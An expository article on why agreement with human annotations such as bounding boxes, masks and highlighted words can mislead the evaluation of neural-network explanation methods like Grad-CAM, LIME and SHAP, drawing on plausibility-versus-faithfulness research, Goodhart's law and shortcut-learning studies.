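# How agreement with human annotations can mislead the evaluation of neural network explanations

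## What it means to check an explanation against a ground truth

A neural network that classifies images uses millions of learned numbers to turn pixel values into a score for each possible label, and nobody can read those numbers as reasons. An explanation method takes a trained network and one input and reports what the output was based on. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops these methods, often judge an explanation by comparing it with what a person would have pointed to.

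Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "dog", and an explanation method produces a heatmap that is brightest over the pixels that mattered most to that output. A researcher compares the heatmap with an outline that someone has drawn around the dog, which the field calls the "ground truth". The outline shows where the dog is, whereas the heatmap should show which pixels the network's output depended on. These may be different pixels, since a network can output "dog" based on a leash or a lawn. If it did, a heatmap that covers the dog is wrong, and the researcher would be mistaken to take its near-perfect overlap with the outline as proof of a good explanation.

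Such pictures are common in the literature. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, with one heatmap for "boxer" that covers the dog and another for "tiger cat" that covers the cat. In a later experiment, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmap for "boxer" still covered the dog. They reasonably count this as robustness, since the heatmap explains the "boxer" score, not the "airliner" decision. But its overlap score would still be high, so a high overlap does not even show that the network recognised the dog.

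### How the methods arrive at their scores

A heatmap is one form of feature attribution, which scores each pixel, word, graph edge or other part of the input by its importance to the output. Attribution methods differ in how they compute these scores.

Gradient methods take the derivative of the class score (the network's raw number for one label) with respect to every pixel. Each derivative measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. The resulting maps show fine detail but can be poor at distinguishing classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that two refined versions, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, produced nearly the same map for the cat as for the dog.

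Grad-CAM, their own method, works at a coarser level. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over the image. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of grids (14 by 14 cells each in VGG-16, a standard network of the time), and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern turned up. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th grid and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per grid, then adds up the grids with those weights:

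$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, on the reasoning that they probably belong to other classes in the picture. The heatmap is $L^c$ stretched to the size of the photograph.

Occlusion does not use the network's internals. It covers one patch of the image with a constant value, runs the network again and measures how far the class score falls, then repeats this with the patch in a new position. Each position requires another run. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* that the user has to choose the patch size and step length.

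Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which also removes parts of the input, but many at a time. It divides a text into words, or an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes thousands of copies in which a random selection of the parts is missing. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the network's outputs $f$ on those copies by minimising

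$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the original $x$, $z'$ is the list of parts still present in the copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like $x$. The explanation consists of the coefficients of $g$, and a cap on the number of parts $g$ may use, ten in many of the experiments, keeps it short enough to read.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The input parts are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Each part's score is the average change in the output when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Twenty parts form more than a million subsets, so SHAP programs usually estimate the average or use the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

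### What people mark

For photographs, the usual annotation is a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object, or a mask, which follows the object's outline pixel by pixel. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test explanations, also includes studies that compare explanations with landmarks and with maps of human attention.

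Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with the annotated boxes in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They kept the part of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum, drew a rectangle around the largest connected piece and compared that rectangle with the annotated one. For the network's top label, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of the images and a gradient method on 61.1%. The ImageNet contest's rules also count a wrong label as a failure, and the network mislabelled 30.4% of the images, so about half of each method's failures are labelling errors unrelated to the heatmap.

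Annotators of *HateXplain*, a dataset for detecting hate speech, highlight the parts of a text that justify the label they chose. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, says these highlights can be used as "ground-truth explanations". An evaluator can then measure how much the words that an explanation method ranks highest overlap with the highlighted words. In medicine, annotators may mark a region of a scan instead. The reference answer does not have to come directly from a person. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) notes that some evaluators let a second AI model draw the region.

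These annotations do not all record the same thing. The *HateXplain* highlights are people's reasons for a judgement. Annotators drew the ImageNet boxes to show where objects are, so that researchers could test object localisation. The boxes become "reasons" only when later researchers treat them that way.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that evaluations of explanations often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation shorter than the model itself leaves something out.

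An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model, or faithful without being plausible. As an example of the first case, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator, trained on justifications that people wrote, that produces a justification for each of a model's decisions. Its justifications will sound right because it learned to imitate human ones, but nothing in the training ties them to what the model computed.

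The best-known case of the reverse comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. LIME's explanation for a husky misclassified as a wolf highlighted the snow. As Nauta and colleagues observe, this explanation is correct but would score badly against a mask of the animal. Ranking explanation methods by overlap with the animal would therefore penalise LIME for a correct explanation. The explanations also helped people notice the classifier's fault. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

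Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. A convincing explanation will not put the judge on guard, as a crude one might. Better decisions by users don't show that explanations are faithful either. In another imagined case, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

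Both ideas have several names in the literature. Nauta and colleagues call plausibility "coherence" and faithfulness "correctness", while other papers call them "persuasiveness" and "truthfulness". Scores that compare explanations with boxes and masks are often called "localization". The meaning of "fidelity" varies between papers. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it for alignment with the model rather than with domain knowledge, which makes it close to faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues use it to mean only that a simplified stand-in gives the same outputs as the model, though it may compute them very differently.

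### How common the practice is, and why

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 58% tested the method quantitatively and 22% ran a study with users. A third offered only examples. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports from the same review that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation (37.6%) used plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria. That number probably understates the reliance on plausibility, since researchers who only show a few sensible-looking heatmaps are also relying on it, without scoring it. The same article cites a study of 25 machine learning practitioners in which 32% chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

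The review stops at 2020, but *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a newer systematic review, still lists plausibility among the qualities an explanation should have, and *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) describes overlap with human-marked words as a common measure for language models. Some recent work does separate plausibility from faithfulness. Andres and colleagues tested explanations on photographs of a workspace that people share with a robotic arm. The brightest point of LIME's heatmaps fell inside the hand-drawn box every time, compared with 93.75% of the time for D-RISE, a method built for detecting objects. They classified this result as localization and measured faithfulness separately, by deleting the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest and observing the detector's output.

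The most obvious reason to score explanations by their agreement with annotations is that it costs less than a user study. The boxes and highlights often exist already, and a computer can score thousands of explanations against them overnight, while researchers running a user study have to recruit and pay people for each comparison. The score is also repeatable, since two laboratories using the same model, settings and annotations should get the same number. Nauta and colleagues quote a complaint that user studies, by contrast, are "rarely replicable or even comparable".

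Intuition also leads researchers to compare explanations with human annotations. People judge one another's explanations by whether the reasons make sense, and they judge a machine's explanations the same way. Machine learning practice reinforces this habit, because comparing outputs with human labels is the proper way to grade a classifier, and grading an explanation that way looks like the same procedure (whether it is depends on what the score should show). A plausible explanation is also easier to follow, and many researchers take it as a sign that the network has learned the features people use and will predict well. These reasons are understandable, but they mean that researchers usually use the agreement score as a proxy for faithfulness, which is hard to measure directly.

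### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made the classic remark about proxies in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. In the wording he repeated in Goodhart (2006), a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". McIntyre (2000) relays the explanation that this happens in finance because institutions can easily devise new types of asset. When a central bank steers by one measure of money, business can move into forms that the measure leaves out. Most people now quote the version "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern adapted in 1997 from Keith Hoskin's work on accountability.

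Goodhart's law is an adage, not a theorem, and it does not specify how quickly a proxy becomes unreliable. In banking, this happens only when people adapt to the rule. With explanations, selection is enough, even if nobody tries to game the score. Small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations of the same network, and a researcher who keeps whichever agrees best with the annotations has made the score a target. That choice favours anything that increases the overlap, including highlighting the most prominent object in the picture, whether or not the network used it.

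Design decisions can exert the same pressure in a milder form. Selvaraju and colleagues had an independent reason for the ReLU step in Grad-CAM, but they also supported it by noting that the heatmaps localise objects less well without it. Nauta and colleagues insist that evaluators test plausibility and faithfulness separately, yet they see the "most promising potential" for the field in building measures of explanation quality into training. Their review already has a category for methods that build agreement into training, in which developers supply ground-truth explanations and train the model to reproduce them.

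## Deciding what an agreement score is supposed to show

It helps to decide what an annotation describes before treating agreement with it as a target. "Ground truth" can mean at least three different things, and an explanation can match one but not the others.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

A reference answer may describe what makes the label correct in the world. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier. The body of the car makes "car" the right label, even in a showroom or on a beach. A highway often appears in the background of the training photographs labeled "car", but it is not what makes the label correct.

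A reference answer may instead record the annotator's reason, which is what a person points to when asked why the label is right. For a photograph of a car, the reason is nearly the same as the basis of the label. In a chest X-ray the two can differ, because the illness is in the patient's lungs and a radiologist can outline only what shows in the image. Two radiologists may also draw different outlines. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that people construct every ground truth, recommends that researchers build several reference answers for the same problem and compare the results, and that dataset creators specify the contexts in which others should use their data.

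The remaining possibility is the model's evidence, meaning the parts of the input that this particular model's output depended on. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the process that generated the data from the model's behaviour, and tests explanation methods only against the model's behaviour. If a car classifier relies on the highway, a correct explanation highlights the highway. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) likewise holds that an explanation must be true to the model and not to the data.

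If a researcher swaps in a different model, the correct explanation may change, but the human-drawn outline of the car stays the same. An annotation that doesn't depend on the model cannot, by itself, show whether an explanation of that model is correct.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrated the problem with a linear classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products to get a score for each digit, so the products are an exact explanation of that score. This explanation scored 100% on the pointing game, which counts a hit when the explanation's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the annotated box. Wang and Wang then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every digit's score. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the predictions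 did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing game score fell to 0%, although the explanation was still exact.

A pixel that raises all ten scores equally is a poor answer to "why 7?" because it cannot change whether the network picks 7 or 1. But a corner pixel that did change the network's choice would lower the pointing game score just as much.

Nobody can inspect a large network in this way to find the evidence it uses, so researchers use human annotations as a substitute, which works better in some conditions than in others.

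### A small model of the agreement score

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a network relies on the annotated evidence in a share $r$ of cases and on something else in the rest. An explanation method reports the network's true evidence with probability $q$, so $q$ is its faithfulness. When it does not, its output still lands on the annotation with probability $h$, perhaps because the annotated object is large or because the method tends to highlight objects. The expected agreement score is

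$$A = q\,r + (1-q)\,h$$

The term $qr$ is the share of explanations that are faithful and match the annotation, which faithful explanations do only when the network used the annotated evidence. The term $(1-q)h$ is the share that are unfaithful but match anyway. If $h$ is fixed, raising $q$ by 0.1 changes the agreement $A$ by $0.1\,(r-h)$, so agreement rises with faithfulness only if $r$ is greater than $h$.

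The table shows the formula applied to four imaginary methods. The "object finder" outlines the most prominent object in the picture, and its outline depends little on the network.

| Method | $q$ | $h$ | $A$ when $r = 0.7$ | $A$ when $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak method | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.475 |
| Better method | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Highly faithful method | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.655 | 0.925 |
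| Object finder | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

With $r = 0.7$, the score ranks the three methods that share $h = 0.25$ correctly. Something similar happens when methods are crude and their errors scatter over the image, because every method's errors then hit the annotation at about the chance rate. The ranking fails when the comparison includes a method whose errors land mostly on the object. The object finder scores 0.90, while a perfectly faithful method would score only 0.70, because it would correctly identify other evidence in 30% of cases. An object finder that did not use the network at all would score even higher, at 0.95.

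A very high score is therefore a bad sign for this network. Since $h$ cannot exceed 1, $q$ cannot exceed $(1-A)/(1-r)$, so a method that scores 0.90 is faithful in at most a third of cases. If a researcher tries hundreds of variants and some behave like the object finder, keeping the top scorer will mean choosing one of those.

The object finder is often right by luck, because highlighting the object is correct whenever the network used the object. Across all cases, it identifies the network's evidence about 73% of the time, compared with about 92% for the highly faithful method. But in the cases that someone checking the network most needs to know about, where the network used something other than the object, the object finder is right only 20% of the time and the faithful method 90%.

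For simplicity, the model treats an explanation as either matching the annotation or missing it, whereas real scores measure partial overlap. It also places the network's evidence entirely inside or entirely outside the annotation, though a real network can use a dog and its leash together. The model assumes that a method is equally faithful in both situations, and that its errors are equally likely to land on the annotation in both. If a method is more faithful when the evidence is a large, distinct object, it will score better than its average faithfulness warrants. Finally, the formula treats $r$ as known, but a real evaluator has to estimate it with separate experiments on the network.

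### Four ways in which selection spoils the score

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Agreement scores can fail in all four ways.

In the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A researcher who tests a hundred settings of an explanation method on the same 200 images will pick a winner that leads partly because of luck with those images. The damage is limited, because the winner is probably still better than average, and a second test on new images will remove much of the luck.

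Extremal failures are harder to notice. They occur when selection reaches a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the small model, this range begins above a score of 0.70. Up to that score, a rise can reflect greater faithfulness, but only methods that are sometimes unfaithful can score higher. Someone who had learned from crude methods that a higher score means a better explanation would get no warning when scores passed 0.70.

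The harm done by selecting on a proxy depends on how much the proxy can differ from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. This result does not apply directly to agreement scores, because they cannot exceed 1, but object finders have an effect similar to that of extreme discrepancies.

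Causal failures involve an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without improving learning. Similarly, a developer could multiply every heatmap by the output of a separate object detector. This would improve the overlap with human annotations but add no information about the network. The intervention can also act on a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a scoring model that might learn to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for its score would then produce longer answers that are no better. If compact heatmaps usually come from faithful methods, trimming a diffuse heatmap would raise its score without making it more faithful.

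The adversarial kind requires another party with its own goals. A lender whose model uses a forbidden cue could tailor its explanations to the reasons an inspector expects. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites an experiment in which such explanations made 47 law students trust an unfair bail model more. Without such a party, selecting a method in good faith can still produce regressional and extremal failures, and redesigning a method to raise its score can produce causal ones.

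### Are people's reasons the right standard?

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that human explanations are the wrong standard for judging explanations of AI, although human labels are the right standard for judging a classifier's predictions. It compares an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, which reveals something hidden. An explanation is accurate if it matches the network's decision process, just as a scan is accurate if it matches the patient's body. Since people and networks decide differently, a person's reasons do not show how the network decided.

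Jacovi and Goldberg, whose paper distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, add that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct labels, since a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. An annotation marks the reason for the correct label, so it does not show what caused a mistake.

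These arguments show that matching an annotation is not what makes an explanation correct. An annotation might still be a useful indicator of correctness, and the article's case against that is weaker. It uses a causal diagram to show that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is given, because plausibility depends on how the explanation compares with people's reasons and faithfulness on how it compares with the network. It infers that plausibility cannot be an effective indicator of faithfulness. But two examiners who mark the same essays separately are independent in the same sense, and their marks still tend to agree because good essays impress them both. Plausibility and faithfulness can likewise rise together across a set of explanations, as they do for the three methods with $h = 0.25$ in the table.

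The article's stronger argument is that people normally take a convincing reason as a sign that the conclusion is true, but nothing in the usual development of explanation methods ties plausible explanations to correct predictions. If researchers keep the network fixed and switch to a method that gives more plausible explanations, the explanations of the network's errors will become more plausible too. The article's data on 16 methods fit this expectation. It calls a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading".

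It also proves a limit on how much such explanations can help. Suppose that an AI system is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and that the doctor accepts 70% of the system's answers, regardless of whether they are right. Together they will be right in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87% of cases. Any such mixture falls between the two individual rates, so the pair cannot outperform the better of the two. They can do so only if the explanations are more convincing when the system is right than when it is wrong. The proof assumes that the doctor either adopts the system's answer or gives the one they would have given alone, though real doctors may do neither. The article therefore treats plausibility as a signal, and argues that evaluators should measure how closely it tracks correct predictions, or whatever else the user wants to find out, instead of trying to maximise it.

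### Does the score grade the network or the method?

A low agreement score has at least two possible causes. The explanation method may have misidentified the evidence the network used, or it may have correctly shown that the network used something other than what people marked. Akhavan Rahnama calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the "blame problem".

The dispute has practical consequences in medicine. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays, found a poor match and concluded that doctors could not rely on the heatmaps. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) reply in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that the poor match may come from the networks rather than the heatmaps. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, then trained two versions of it a little further. An added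 penalty pushed the Grad-CAM heatmaps into the radiologists' outlines in one version and out of them in the other.

The three versions were about equally good at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Their AUCs were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Yet the hit rate was 11% for the original network, 58% for the version trained towards the outlines and 3% for the version trained away from them. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, the hit rates were 36%, 93% and 0%, in the same order. All the explanations came from Grad-CAM, so a researcher who used the hit rate to judge Grad-CAM would have rated it anywhere from excellent to useless, depending on the network.

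Baniecki and colleagues conclude that agreement scores primarily evaluate the network, or the network and the method in combination. Their experiment shows that the score depends on both, but it is less clear that the network matters most. They did not test whether the extra training changed the evidence the network uses. The training may have changed only the heatmaps, in which case Grad-CAM would be at fault. They note that explanations can be changed without making a network less accurate. When several methods explain the same fixed network, any differences in their scores must come from the methods.

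A larger experiment in the same paper also suggests that both the network and the explanation method matter. Baniecki and colleagues combined three types of network with four explanation methods, trained each combination towards and away from the outlines, and measured the resulting gap in agreement. The other two network types widened the gap by 0.031 and 0.058 relative to the simplest network. Two of the other methods widened it by 0.026 and 0.038 relative to the simplest method, and one narrowed it by 0.044. These effects are similar in size, but the extra training worked poorly for the method that narrowed the gap, and the team trained each network from only one random starting point.

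Wang and Wang give a clearer example of the network being responsible for poor heatmaps. They took an untrained VGG-16, which labelled 0.102% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, and altered the photographs imperceptibly until it labelled 99.956% correctly. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for this network looked much less sensible than those for a trained one. The untrained network has learned nothing about dogs or cars, so there is no reason to expect its evidence to lie on them, and a low overlap with human annotations would not count against Grad-CAM.

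### The case for agreement scores

Researchers who use these scores often assume that a well-trained network recognises an object by the features of the object itself. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption openly and makes it because a network's real evidence is hard to find. An explanation can then be tested by checking whether its heatmap finds the object. Li, Bai and colleagues do not expect the heatmap to cover the whole object, since a few parts may have been enough for the network. The pointing game suits this view because it only requires the highest-scoring pixel to fall inside the annotation.

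In the small model, this means assuming that $r$ is close to 1. If so, a low score is good evidence against a method. Since $A$ is at least $qr$, $q$ cannot exceed $A/r$. A method that scores 0.30 on a network with $r = 0.95$ is therefore faithful in less than a third of cases, and an evaluator can reasonably use the score to reject it.

High accuracy alone does not justify assuming that a network uses the object. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that ordinary training does not prevent a network from relying on a misleading cue, and such a network can still be accurate on test data that contain the same cue. Li and colleagues themselves use heatmaps to diagnose spurious correlations in a dataset, which would be pointless if well-trained networks always used the object. People want explanations partly because they suspect that the network might be using something else. An evaluator who assumes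 that it uses the object will favour explanation methods that hide its reliance on other cues.

A high score is inconclusive even when the network always uses the object. In the last column of the table, the object finder still scores higher than the highly faithful method, 0.96 to 0.925. The object finder's explanations of that network would mostly be correct, but only by luck, and the evaluator would not learn how it performs on a network that uses a shortcut. Any score $A$ could come from a method with $q = 0$ and $h = A$, so agreement can put an upper limit on a method's faithfulness but never a lower one.

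### What people need from an explanation

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against judging explanations by how convincing people find them, even though explanations are for people. They consider three uses for highlighted words in a text: disputing a decision, debugging a model and deciding whether to take its advice. In all three, the user needs to understand how the model reached its decision. Whoever provides the explanation may want to persuade the user, but the user does not share that goal, even when the decision is right.

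Their example is a system with two parts, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that sees only those words. Developers have trained the selector to imitate human highlights. The system reads a film review whose writer enjoyed learning about the history of Iran and was disappointed only by how short the film was, and it wrongly labels the review negative. The real cause is the word "Iran", and replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But people avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the selector highlights "disappointed" instead. This highlight agrees with what an annotator would mark and makes a prejudice look like an innocent misreading. A user disputing the decision would argue about the wrong word.

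Faithfulness in the usual sense does not prevent this, because the predictor did see only the highlighted word, and it does not guarantee that people will read a highlight correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg took three existing systems of this design and trained another classifier to predict their outputs from the positions of the highlights alone. It was correct 52% to 63% of the time on the sentiment of film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 35% to 42% of the time on four news topics, where chance is 25%. This does not prove that the predictors used the positions, but the design allows it, and a user who looked at the words would not suspect it.

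Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require an explanation to be faithful and also to work in the way its readers assume. To meet that requirement, developers have to study how people interpret explanations, but they do not have to make the explanations resemble the reasons people would give. If users can follow the steps the model took, they can decide for themselves whether those steps were sensible.

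## Testing whether the model uses what people marked

An explanation can highlight something that makes sense to people but that the network did not use to reach a correct answer. To find out how often this could happen, an evaluator has to estimate $r$, the share of cases in which the network relies on the annotated evidence.

### Accurate networks that use other evidence

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of an image that a classifier needs. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Starting from a full photograph, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained. A ResNet18 network correctly labelled about 95% of both the full test photographs and these remnants. It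 did no better than chance when the remaining 5% of pixels were chosen at random. Four people shown remnants of 100 photographs labelled 19.2% of them correctly.

To test whether the search had only found quirks of one network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the remnants. These networks also reached about 95% accuracy on remnants of new photographs, compared with 51% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. The patterns are real regularities in the data, but the 95% may overstate their strength. The search chose each remnant to preserve the first network's answer, so the choice of pixels may itself have conveyed some of that answer.

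On ImageNet, the network could reach 90% confidence from about 9% of an image's pixels on average, and those pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation of such a network should look nonsensical, and that methods biased towards human expectations may mislead people about the network.

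In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of network that several teams had reported as accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like those teams, they took the positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 other X-rays came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

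The heatmaps for this network sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. They also frequently highlighted the small markers that label the body's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the sources. To check whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

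Testing at new hospitals does not catch every shortcut. The team found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of data, so a shortcut based on either could still work at a new hospital. They conclude that signs of disease accounted for less than half of the performance, although they directly measured only the half that disappeared.

### Context in current models

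Newer models still use the background, although the object is their main evidence. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including CLIP, which was trained on photographs paired with captions. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and made 1,137 empty scenes by filling the gaps with plausible scenery. Six representative models lost about 12 to 16 percentage points of accuracy when the object appeared on a plain or noisy background. Given only the empty scene, the six named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. When the researchers pasted objects onto less and less related backgrounds, the accuracy of all 35 models fell, by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related backgrounds.

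Models that answer questions about images have similar problems. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a test of six open-weight models in which the object that a question asked about had been replaced with a different one, so the right answer was always "no". The models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The leading commercial models are stronger and may do better.

Context does not always help. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background lowered one model's object recognition from 91% to 76% but raised another's from 62% to 71%. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues asked models to count things such as the stripes on an altered Adidas logo, and removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. Reliance on the background also varies by class. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found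 that the classes most sensitive to background in one version of CLIP were usually sensitive in other versions, but for one class the relative loss of accuracy was 20% in one version and 80% in another. So an evaluator can't take the value of $r$ from a similar model.

### Why a heatmap may show the object anyway

Some explanation methods outline the object almost regardless of what the network has learned, even when it relies on the background.

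In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, computed the heatmap again and compared it with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that reflects learning should change. In the main version of the test, they randomised the layers one by one from the output to the input and measured how similar the heatmap was to the original at each stage.

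Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values had mixed results. One of these is Integrated Gradients, which also averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it, but a person could still make out the bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), a later rerun, also found that methods that don't modify the gradient computation are sensitive to the weights.

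Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show where the outlines come from. It slides a single filter $w$, three pixels by three, over the image $x$, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. Its output and the gradient for a pixel away from the border are

$$\ell(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

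Here $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even area such as a clear sky, the nine values of $a$ around every pixel are the same, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some of these values change, and so does the gradient. The edge therefore appears in the heatmap whatever numbers the filter contains. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deep networks. If a method multiplies by the pixel values, the photograph's shapes also appear in the heatmap directly.

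Edges often belong to the object that an annotator would outline. Wang and Wang point out that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, would score well on the pointing game while explaining nothing about the network. The edge detector is a real example of the object finder in the small model.

Methods that remove parts of the image can produce outlines for a different reason. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by sampling, both score patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and the borders of these patches come from the photograph. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) ran the randomisation test on these two methods, using two networks, the new heatmaps ranked the pixels quite differently from the originals, but their local shapes still correlated at about 0.86.

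A network may also register an object that does not determine its answer. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them. In some of the images it misclassified, many patches still carried evidence for the right object. The researchers did not establish what caused these errors, but the finding is a reason not to treat evidence of an object inside the network as proof that the object produced the output.

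### Disputes about the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that Guided Backpropagation may have produced similar maps for trained and random networks because of the images used in the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network uses it and a random network also responds to it. Even a faithful method could therefore give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld made pictures with a digit and sometimes an added shape, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In their example maps, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the random network's.

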